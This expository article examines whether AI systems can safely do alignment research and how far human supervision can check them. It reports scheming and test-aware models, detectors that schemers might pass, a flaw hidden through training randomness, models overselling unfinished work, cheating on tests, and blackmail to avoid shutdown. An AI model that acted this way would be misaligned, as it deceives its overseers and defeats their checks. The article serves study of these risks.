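# Automated alignment research and the limits of human supervision

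## What it means to have AI systems do alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run, interpret or evaluate the work, and people do a shrinking share of it. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, have argued for some years that the way to align very capable systems is to get help from slightly less capable ones. Today's models would help align their successors, which would help align the next generation, and so on up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task.

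The definition centers on intention. Paul Christiano, one of the first researchers to work on plans of this kind, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that an aligned system is one that is trying to do what you want it to do. In this sense, an aligned system can still make mistakes, as a well-meaning assistant does. The worrying case is a highly competent system that pursues something else and behaves well only while people are looking. Such a system would pass any test its developers could watch, so the definition covers what happens when nobody can check.

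### Why approval weakens as a training signal

Training an AI system requires some signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, but not whether a car drove "well", so for driving a person demonstrates the task or rates the attempts. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge an agent that does. Developers could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that.

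For tasks that people can judge, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This works well. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, reported in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that RLHF with only about 50,000 comparisons raised human preference scores for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have.

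RLHF, though, rewards answers that human raters approve of. While raters can tell good answers from bad ones, they mostly approve of the good ones. Once they can't, an unsound answer that looks sound earns the same reward as a sound one, and if looking sound is easier than being sound, training drifts towards answers that only look sound. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of an agent that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction and ends up keeping up false appearances, or manipulating users into giving high ratings. This can happen even if the system has no hidden plan. A TIME profile of Leike illustrated the difficulty with a chief executive who asks an AI how to raise profits. She can probably tell whether GPT-4's advice would bankrupt the company, but a later model's advice may be too complicated for her to judge.

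Something like this is already visible in ordinary use. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described models that oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished jobs when they haven't. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that no program can easily check, where supervision is weakest. This is one researcher's account of working with the models, and he does not single out human approval as the cause.

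### From amplification to an automated researcher

Christiano proposed strengthening the supervisor through iterated amplification, in which a person tackles hard questions with the help of several copies of the model in training, and the model then learns from the combined team. The 2018 experiments tested this only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. But each version of the AI system already helped supervise the next, as in later plans.

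*A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022) proposes building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the alignment research needed for more capable systems. The term comes from software start-ups, where a minimum viable product is the least a team can build that is already useful. Leike reasoned that people might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, and that under this plan they would not have to. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. People would not need to come up with fundamentally new ideas themselves, as long as they could recognise a good one, perhaps by picking the best of a hundred or a million that a model had generated. Leike conceded the drawback that a system that speeds up alignment research is probably close in design to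 one that speeds up AI research in general.

By December of that year, Leike had listed several things the system would not need, including internet access, persistent memory, its own goals and extensive knowledge of biology or physics. It could also be inefficient, since it would not have to compete with other products. But he thought its research needed unusually close scrutiny, because it would feed into the design of the next generation of systems and could give an AI system a way to gain power over people.

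OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team would first develop a way to train models on work that people struggle to evaluate. It would rely partly on scalable oversight, the general name for methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The team would then search the resulting model's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

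The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and that OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. It also reported that the company never fulfilled its pledge of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quoted a thread in which Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI replied that it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and that its other research groups would continue the team's work.

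Work on the plan continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, and by January 2026 he judged, in *Alignment is not solved*, that a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. The case for hurrying is mostly that safety work could otherwise fall behind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith described two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI, and in the other they speed up the work of making it safe. If only the capabilities loop gets going, safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, and they run out of time. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the same reason for automating. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028.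 That target is for AI research in general. Some people hope such a system would produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear the process that would lead to it.

### The plan, one generation at a time

Versions of the plan differ in detail. *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out an explicit model of the plan to argue that it can fail even when no AI system is sabotaging it. The paper treats AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before, from Agent 0 to an arbitrary Agent N.

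1. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1.
2. The researchers and agents draw the results together into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1.
4. Agent N+1 joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2, and people hand over a larger fraction of the research.

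Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that occasionally cheats on a coding test is misbehaving but not scheming. The assessment is P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). To justify deployment, this probability must be high and calibrated, so that if researchers give a 99% chance of safety to each of a hundred different systems, about ninety-nine of them are safe. The assessment might be a structured safety argument, a risk report, or one person's judgement after reading everything. Because Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, researchers must also estimate whether anyone will be able to evaluate that research well enough to reach a sound assessment of Agent N+2.

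The logic resembles a proof by induction. It starts from an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and each step uses a trustworthy agent to obtain a slightly more capable trustworthy agent. The hope is that if the gap in capability stays small, Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. Unlike the steps of a mathematical induction, however, these steps are only probable. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each generation has a 99% chance of being safe if the previous one was. The chance that ten generations in a row are safe is then about 90% (0.99^10). At 95% per generation, it is about 60%.

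### Tool, researcher, handoff

The same loop can involve very different amounts of delegation. At the low end, people choose the question and the method, and use the AI system as a tool to write the code or sort the data. Much of the work Leike described at Anthropic in 2025 fits this. By the end of that year, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all research code, doing most of the transcript reading, and running audits in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep such tools.

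With more automation, the AI system works as a researcher and people review what it produces. In work that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude took on ten kinds of alignment failure one at a time. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues sketch how this arrangement might change as automation advances. Early on, people set the targets and write the safety assessments themselves. Later, the agents would invent new methods and new measures of progress, and would increasingly write the assessments too. Human researchers would then review the agents' work and decide what to support next, as a funding body does with its grant holders.

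Handoff is the point after which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of the research. Carlsmith distinguishes it from the alignment MVP, for which he sets a higher bar than Leike did in 2022. Leike required only that the system accelerate alignment research, whereas Carlsmith requires it to safely do all the cognitive work involved at least as well as top human experts. The term "alignment MVP" is most useful as a milestone in this stricter sense. Reaching it does not imply handoff, because the safety of the research might still depend on human supervision and evaluation. In principle, that could remain true even for automated researchers well beyond human level. Supervision would not have to slow the work down, since the research could continue while people evaluate results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem. Deciding how large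 a role to give people would mean weighing extra safety against lost speed.

Leike took a similar position in a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, but also to keep people in the loop long after they had stopped understanding everything the systems did. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes the stated intentions of OpenAI and Anthropic for AI development as a whole in less reassuring terms, with people eventually reduced to reading experimental results and reviewing reports. Whether that would amount to handoff depends on whether those people could still catch a bad result, which the description of their role leaves open.

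### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some research tasks are much easier to delegate than others. In a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, and Bowkis and colleagues built on this distinction.

A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem is the standard example. In alignment research, one crisp task is to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) in experiments where a weak model supervises the training of a strong one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the weak model's answers. Training on the weak model's answers has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, a PGR of 0.75. Crispness is a matter of degree. Bowkis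 and colleagues count writing the code for an experiment as crisp, but add that such jobs are full of small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a particular transcript.

A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can easily spot a bus in a photograph, for example, though nobody can write down a complete rule for doing so. Deciding whether a transcript shows a model deceiving its user is often easy too, because current models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or to deceive in obvious ways.

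Human judgement is systematically wrong on hard-to-supervise tasks. For example, suppose researchers train a small deceptive model to study and find that some method detects its deception. They must then decide how much evidence this result provides about whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Agent N+1 is a different and more capable system, and nobody can safely test it by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Weighing dozens of such results to reach a single probability is even harder.

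Adding reviewers reduces the variable error that makes experts disagree, but not the systematic error they share. Each reviewer's estimate can be written as the truth, plus a bias *b* that all the reviewers share, plus an individual error. Averaging over *n* reviewers shrinks the individual errors in proportion to 1/√*n*, if they are independent, but leaves *b* unchanged. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Polling more of them would not have corrected the mistake.

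Progress in capabilities research is easier to measure, because researchers can usually train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers have made some of their work measurable in the same way. Leike lists several such areas, including weak-to-strong supervision and automated auditing. He also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and does not fully understand why.

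### Understanding, verifying and steering

Until there is a handoff, people still have three jobs, however much of the labour AI systems take on. They have to understand the research, including what the agents did and why it is supposed to work. They have to verify it by establishing that the results are real and support the conclusions. And they have to steer it by choosing which questions to pursue and when to stop. Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at another. For example, a mathematician can trust a computer-checked proof without following it, and a reader can follow every line of a paper without suspecting that the data are faulty.

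The volume of AI research could make human understanding the bottleneck. Leike told Filan that if AI systems did the work of millions of researchers, nobody could look at all of it and give detailed feedback. People could also fail to understand the work if the agents come to rely on concepts that people do not have. In 2026 Leike described present-day alignment as "easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what the models write.

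The amount of human labour available is one limit on verification. If people do 1% of the labour behind each result, the same number of people can support at most a hundred times as many results. At 0.1%, they can support up to a thousand times as many, which is why Leike wanted to automate such a high share. But if properly checking a result takes a tenth of the labour that producing it by hand once took, the supply of checked results can grow at most tenfold, however fast the agents work. Beyond that, a developer must either wait or accept unchecked results.

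Steering takes far less time. Leike estimates that his colleagues spend a very small fraction of their hours on decisions of taste, or research judgement, and suggests that models could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the findings. But steering can still limit what the rest of the work achieves, because a thousand sound experiments on a side issue would barely change the safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks.

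The question for the whole plan is whether people can still understand, verify and steer the work of each Agent N as agents grow more capable and people do less of the research. They would need to do this well enough, and quickly enough, to justify their confidence in the overall safety assessment of Agent N+1.

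## The argument that delegation only postpones the alignment problem

At each step of the plan, a person or an AI system has to vouch for the research behind the next agent. Some critics think this dependence is enough to show, without any experiments, that the plan will fail. Their objection has four premises.

1. Before a developer uses Agent N's research to build Agent N+1, someone must confirm that the research is sound. It may contain mistakes, or Agent N may have sabotaged it.
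2. If people do the confirming, the work can go no faster than they can understand it.
3. If an AI system does the confirming, people need a good reason to trust that system on work they cannot check.
4. To have such a reason, people must already know how to make an AI system trustworthy where they cannot check its output. That was the problem they wanted the AI systems to solve.

The critics conclude that developers will have to either wait for human readers or assume at some point that a solution has been found. The core problem of alignment is how to make a system trustworthy where people cannot check its output. On this view, delegation passes that problem from one generation of systems to the next without ever solving it.

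Some critics compare human review of automated alignment research to a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. The comparison circulates in online arguments about iterated alignment and may come from *The Compendium* (2024), by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, which argues at length that AI could cause human extinction. These critics grant that reviewing may be easier than discovering, but they think the preschoolers would still need years to confirm a single breakthrough. Leahy and colleagues think coexisting safely with superhuman AI would take Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding.

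The preschoolers face something like the gap between people today and a superintelligence, which is much wider than the gap at the first step of the plan. They also have no help. *High level hopes for AI alignment* describes an eight-year-old in a similar position, who has to choose among job candidates, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The child might get the candidates to criticise one another, and then only have to check some basic facts. This works if the candidates don't collude and their disagreements come down to facts a child can check.

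### Solving the problem by assumption

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a broader version of this criticism of the whole field. Soares expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", when their abilities start to carry over to many new areas but whatever made them behave well does not. He thinks the hard problem is keeping a system pointed at a chosen goal through that change. He discussed a series of research proposals in imagined dialogues, warning that he had probably misunderstood some, and concluded that most either missed the hard problem or assumed it away.

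Two of these dialogues come close to discussing AI systems that do alignment research, though none is directly about it. The first is about truthful AI. If a system reliably told the truth, people could ask it whether it was plotting to deceive them, and how to fix that. Soares answered that nobody knows how to build a powerful system that would reliably keep making something as simple as diamonds after the turn, and "truth" is much harder to specify than "diamond". Anyone who could make the system reliably truthful would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

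The other dialogue concerns a second AI system, trained alongside the first to report the information the first one has. The second system could fall behind just as the first became dangerous. If it kept up, people would have a second highly capable system and would need a way to keep it honest too. This is the same regress as in the core-cost objection, where trusting the checker is as hard as trusting the system it checks.

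Much of this argument depends on the turn being sharp. If abilities grow gradually, people may notice a checker falling behind while they can still respond. Soares does not expect much more warning than people already have, so in his view a run of good results from today's models would be weak reassurance. But he called the problem "normally hard" rather than extraordinarily difficult, and blamed his pessimism on how few people were working on it. Plans to delegate could worsen that shortage if researchers leave the hard part to a future AI system and work on something else in the meantime.

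In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and would say so if it were honest. They argue that a system that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such a system before solving alignment. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's commitment of computing power but could not see how its plan made the hard parts easier rather than harder.

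The book's argument holds only if no AI system is both capable enough to solve the alignment problem and limited enough for people to supervise. Defenders of delegation think a system roughly as capable as a good human researcher would be both.

### A researcher no better than its supervisors

In January 2026, Leike argued that instead of aligning superintelligence themselves, people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it more than themselves to do that research well. Alignment researchers could understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, so could a model that matched them at alignment research. People would therefore have to do the core work of alignment only for a system whose research they could still follow.

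Leike's conclusion holds only if enough human-level research could solve the alignment problem. Otherwise, a human-level AI researcher could not solve it either, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be right. The two sides agree on this, but disagree about whether human-level research could solve the problem given far more labour and time than people alone could supply.

"Human-level" is also imprecise. An AI system can write code much better than its supervisors while judging evidence worse than they do, so there may be no stage at which it matches them in everything. And although the argument shows that people could read any particular piece of the work, it doesn't show that they could read enough of it.

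Leike also had evidence that developers could make such a system behave. In early 2025, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people at high rates, which worried him enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic. He later wrote that the memo "didn't age well". In Anthropic's automated audits, the Claude models released in September and November 2025 each did better than their predecessors. A modest amount of new training data almost eliminated one class of failures, including blackmail to avoid being shut down.

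Leike calls these audits very imperfect. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic removed a dataset that encouraged this, the resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is evidence that people can correct a model whose behaviour they understand, but it is weaker evidence about later generations. Leike says many of the same methods would no longer work in the same way once people could not understand what the model was doing.

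Carlsmith defends building a human-level system first by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people work out everything themselves. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and then continue with its help. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. The definitions make this plausible, since an aligned superintelligence could itself safely do expert-level alignment research. So if people could succeed on the humans-only path, they could also succeed on the MVP path.

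The MVP path may also be the only one that works, if people can build the MVP but not the superintelligence. If both work, Carlsmith expects the MVP path to be faster, though he acknowledges that how much easier an MVP is to build is open to dispute. He also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of top-level alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. Someone would therefore probably have had a capable enough system for some time before a disaster, and the difficulty would have been getting it to do the research safely.

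The comparison is a reply to people who would prefer to solve alignment by human effort alone and then build superintelligence. It is a weaker reply to people who would rather not build superintelligence at all, because delegation could be no harder than the human-only path and still be infeasible. Carlsmith considers the possibility that both paths fail. People could then refrain from building superintelligence, or try to enhance human researchers, for example through whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software). Even then, automated research that fell short of an MVP could help by producing evidence that neither path would work.

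### Trust passed along a chain

Even if people build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, they still have to get from there to superintelligence. Josh Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they can do it in small steps, with each system aligning a slightly smarter successor. Clymer takes the book's core argument to be that nobody can predict what AI systems will do once they are far more powerful than they were in training. But with small steps, no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself.

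Clymer anticipates the objection that delegation only divides one large step into many small ones and hides the danger. Clymer replies that the labour available for oversight grows as the systems become more capable. Later agents do work that is harder to evaluate, but they also put more effort into evaluating it. People would need to establish trust only at the start, and Clymer thinks that a system they can trust with year-long research tasks would probably be enough. On this view, people can leave the confirming to an AI system if the first one is trustworthy enough for the next small step, even without a general solution to alignment.

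Some defenders of delegation compare alignment to a ball resting in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but goes over the edge after a hard one. If alignment works like this, agents that are still mostly trustworthy will notice and repair small faults, so errors need not accumulate from one generation to the next. The defenders also propose comparing the agents with the people they would replace, who make mistakes and leak secrets, rather than with perfect safety. Delegation would then be justified once the agents did the job more safely than those people.

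Critics of delegation first argue that human approval is a weak training signal. If all the jurors for an essay prize hold the same mistaken view of a scientific question, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to write essays they like, and it won't learn from those verdicts to correct their mistake.

Defenders propose training the model on how people improve their views, rather than on the views they hold now. Developers would then test whether it responds to new evidence as the most reasonable people do. If it did, and developers could rule out faking, they could let it reason for much longer than any person could. It should then reach roughly the conclusions that careful people would reach given the same time. Critics point out that this assumes the model's good habits on problems people can check will carry over to problems they can't. That assumption is also the main point in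 dispute in the core-cost objection, so defenders need evidence for it.

Another criticism concerns how each generation of systems produces a better one. In a simple version of the chain, many copies of a system that can work for three months combine their efforts to match one that can work for six. Critics reply that extra workers can't speed up some problems because the steps must be done in order, and that much is lost when each worker passes only a summary to the next. They add that a combination of safe parts is not always safe. Defenders mostly concede the first point and say they described pooling only because it is simple. They expect the gains to come from ordinary training on problems with known answers, and partly from training on harder ones with AI help. This makes the plan depend even more on whether good behaviour carries over from problems people can check to problems they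 can't.

An AI system that can do research alone for a year has to plan, notice mistakes and rethink its approach, so it can probably also reason about its own goals. Critics therefore suspect that building the first trustworthy AI researcher requires solving most of the alignment problem. They also warn that a system may seem aligned only because it is too weak to be dangerous. Defenders answer that nobody yet knows how readily human-level systems scheme, and that researchers can study this in systems whose behaviour people can still examine.

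Studying scheming would help most if developers knew what to do when they caught a system doing it. Training the system to stop might only teach it to hide better. Defenders of delegation propose instead to use the detector only as a test, discarding any model that fails and training a new one by a different method. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the available methods produce schemers, and that the detector catches nine schemers in ten and never flags an honest model. About one in eleven of the models that pass will be a schemer. But if 99% of the methods produce schemers, about ten in eleven of the models that pass the same detector will be schemers, and a pass would give developers dangerous false confidence.

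### The chain in numbers

The risk need not be the same at every step. If *r*ₖ is the risk of an undetected failure at step *k*, given that every earlier step was sound, a chain of 20 steps holds with probability

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*₂₀).

The result depends heavily on whether the risk stays level, falls or rises. The following cases all start from an illustrative risk of 2%.

| Risk of undetected failure at each step | Chance that all 20 steps hold |
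|---|---|
| 2% every time | 67% |
| 2% at first, then halving at each step | 96% |
| 2% at first, then growing by a tenth of itself at each step | 30% |

When the risk halves at each step, the total chance of failure stays below 4% however long the chain is, because 2% + 1% + 0.5% and so on never reaches 4%. When the risk grows by a tenth at each step, the last step alone has a risk of about 12%. The first step looks the same in all three cases, so a developer could not tell from its success which case applies.

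Smaller steps do not necessarily help. Forty steps at 1% risk each have the same 67% chance of all holding as 20 steps at 2%. Halving the size of a step helps only if it cuts the risk of that step by more than half. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, 40 steps at 0.5% have about an 82% chance of all holding. The ball-in-a-bowl picture supports that kind of gain, since a push half as strong may be much less than half as likely to send the ball over the edge. But if each generation passes on a fixed fraction of its errors uncorrected, smaller steps spread the same total risk over more generations.

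The risk would tend to fall if each generation of models improved the tools for checking the next. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, sees interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a promising tool of this kind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly when people test it, but is not clearly any better at avoiding thoughts about the deception while it does so. He also wants training to make good behaviour a stable "basin of attraction", so that it takes stronger pressure in the wrong direction to do lasting damage.

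Several things could increase the risk as AI systems build their successors. Because capability is easier to measure than alignment, an agent may at some point be able to build a successor that it cannot align. New abilities may also bring new kinds of failure. A method that stops a model from making up facts may do little about flattery. Critics compare this with computer security, where patching old holes has not brought the number of holes to zero because programmers keep adding features. Soares expects many gains in ability to come from outside the training process, much as people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than genes. Training that corrected a system's goals as its abilities grew could then miss much of that growth.

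### How hard the problem is

Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty devised by his colleague Chris Olah. At the easy end, alignment is trivial or comparable to building a steam engine. Harder levels are comparable to the Apollo programme and then to the P versus NP problem, a famously difficult question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger places alignment at the easy end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and in that case he does not expect them to fail. He thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because developers have not yet met the problems that would make alignment hard.

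Hubinger's main example is long-horizon training. A developer might train a model to run a business for months and reward it for the money it makes. A model that gathers resources and resists interruption would tend to do well at this task. It could also learn to behave well during training to keep its own goals, and rewarding good results would then no longer correct those goals. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20 to 25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem, higher than he gave the other two routes he considered. In late 2025, he still thought it was the most concerning of the three and wrote that developers had barely begun this kind of training.

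The misaligned behaviour that developers had seen by then was mostly easy to spot, because models tended to write their bad intentions in their reasoning. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such behaviour better. Developers can therefore learn little from their success with the obvious cases about how difficult the hidden ones will be.

If alignment is as large a problem as Apollo was, the case for automating the research is stronger, but the work is also harder for humans to review. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that Apollo, together with the rocketry it built on, took about 3.5 million person-years. A thousand researchers would need 3,500 years to do that much work. If AI systems did 99% of it, those researchers would still need 35 years to do the rest, and at 99.9% they would need three and a half. These figures assume that a person-year of alignment research achieves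 as much as a person-year of rocketry, and nobody knows whether it does. They do show how a developer and a critic can agree that alignment is this hard, yet the developer finds automation indispensable while the critic doubts that people could keep up.

Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but does not think it lets people avoid the hard parts. Automation comes gradually, so researchers may reach those parts while they are still doing much of the work themselves. Aligning the automated researcher could itself require solving some of the hard problems. People who have not worked on those problems also won't know what to build the system for or how to tell whether it is doing well. And in a race between developers, there may be too little time to leave everything until the end.

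For these reasons, the core-cost objection depends on whether AI systems become good researchers before the hard problems appear. If they do, they can help with those problems while people can still judge the help. Otherwise, people have to solve the problems before they can trust the help. The objection's premises, Carlsmith's comparison and Clymer's chain do not establish which will happen first.

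Each step in the chain might carry a 0.2% risk of failure in an easy world and a 20% risk in a hard one. The chance that all twenty steps hold is then about 96% in the easy world and about 1% in the hard one. Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely should put the overall chance near 49%, although the chance in either world is far from that figure. Most of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists could come from which world they expect, even if they accept all of each other's reasoning.

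A developer who moves beyond what people can check must have some grounds for trusting the system that does the checking. It is unclear from argument alone how hard those grounds are to obtain for an automated researcher slightly better than people, and a record of past successes would answer the question only slowly. To be 95% confident that a constant risk of failure is below 2% per step, a developer would need about 150 sound steps in a row, many more than the 20 in the example. Any undetected failure would also appear in the record as a success. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from experiments within a single generation, on problems where the experimenters already know the right answer.

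## Whether checking alignment research is easier than doing it

Delegation saves labour only if people can confirm that alignment research is sound with much less effort than it takes to do the research. Leike argued in December 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many fields, probably including alignment research, and this was one of his main reasons for optimism.

### Why checking might be easier

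Leike's most exact example comes from computer science. For a large class of problems, known as NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Sudoku, one of the examples in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is similar. Solving a puzzle may mean trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid.

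Leike found the same pattern in everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it. If those judgements were worthless, Leike reasoned, firms that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

The example closest to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference where two committees judged the same submissions. By Leike's estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At 77% agreement, each would still reject nearly half of the papers the other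 accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike claimed only that reviewers can tell whether a paper is good enough for NeurIPS, and left open whether such papers advance human knowledge.

He also named exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label promises without a laboratory, so poor products often flood the market. Work designed to mislead may be especially hard to check. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. If reviewers thought a program might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

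### Clients who don't know what they need

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main obstacle to delegating alignment research is that the people delegating it know too little about it. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares them to the client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client knows too little to see that the request is impossible. Such a client can't reliably tell real experts from confident impostors. For the same reason, human raters who don't understand alignment can't reliably reward expert work when they train a model. They may also never find out that the work was bad, in which case they can't improve it by trial and error.

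Wentworth gives an example of a check that yields a correct finding but doesn't show whether a model's answer is reliable. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model answers with whatever text would probably follow that question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that they contain no reasoning about how to deceive anyone. Their manager therefore trusts the answer, although it doesn't depend on whether the plan is any good. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler. He recommends that people who delegate alignment research learn as much as they can about aligning systems smarter than themselves, since even partial knowledge makes them better at delegating it.

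A critical reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that people can often follow an idea they could not have invented, so a client with some understanding can get value from an expert with more. The reviewer added that an AI system could learn to explain its work as clearly as possible, but that amateurs at alignment could not test whether a system that explains other subjects honestly also explains alignment honestly. The reviewer thought delegation might still be useful to a very cautious developer who moved one step at a time, and dangerous to a reckless one.

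In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) extends the point to ordinary shopping. He believes that most of the things in his house are bad in ways he never noticed when he bought them, such as a desk and screen that give him a sore neck. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults buyers overlook, and he expects AI systems' alignment research to have the same kind of faults.

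Several people replied that Wentworth had refuted the wrong claim, because checking can be hard and still be much easier than doing the work. A buyer who misses some of a chair's faults can still tell that it is comfortable, and is better off than if they had to build one. Wentworth answered that for AI risk, a single property could be enough to block delegation if people's survival depended on it and they could not check it. His first candidate is strategic deception.

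The two sides are partly talking about different things. Leike compares the effort of checking research with the effort of doing it, while Wentworth is concerned with the flaws that checkers miss. Reviewers could do 1% as much work as the researchers, catch 99 flaws out of 100, and still miss the one that makes the plan fatal. Sudoku doesn't have this problem because its rules define exactly what a correct answer is. Wentworth argues that most real problems are outside NP because nobody can write down an exact test for a correct answer. More computing power would not help a reviewer who doesn't know what to check for.

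### Whether most convincing proposals would be bad

Wentworth and Christiano argued over whether checking alignment research is easier than doing it in a 2022 online discussion of Leike's proposal for an alignment MVP. Wentworth objected that developers who select research because it looks promising to a human reviewer also select research that fools the reviewer. Christiano thought it very unclear how serious this problem would be. He placed alignment somewhere between mathematics, where recognising good work is far easier than producing it, and fields that rest on complicated judgements. Wentworth replied that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because people have found exact formulations of what those fields study, and that alignment has none yet. Christiano answered that recognising a good formulation is also easier than finding one.

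Wentworth then offered a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal, only a tiny fraction would be good, because a good proposal has to meet a further, complicated condition. Another participant illustrated a similar idea with invented numbers, supposing 2^100 correct proposals and 2^200 that would still look right to an expert after a month of study. Five years of study would cut the convincing ones to 2^150, which still leaves about a million billion for every correct one.

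Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to proposals by human researchers, and he thought it only partly true of those. Its conclusion is also the same for any imperfect reviewer, however good, which he took as a sign that it misses what matters. He thought it easier to fool people who look only briefly than to do good work. With a long evaluation and well-informed critics, he expected good work to become the easier way to win approval, though how soon would depend on the kind of work.

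Wentworth answered that human authors can examine their own thinking, and that people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a result. He doubted that this would hold for an AI system, whose real reasoning might be so unlike ours that it would be easier to fake a readable account than to follow the reasoning itself. But he agreed with Christiano that much of their disagreement was about whether better reviewers would make a difference.

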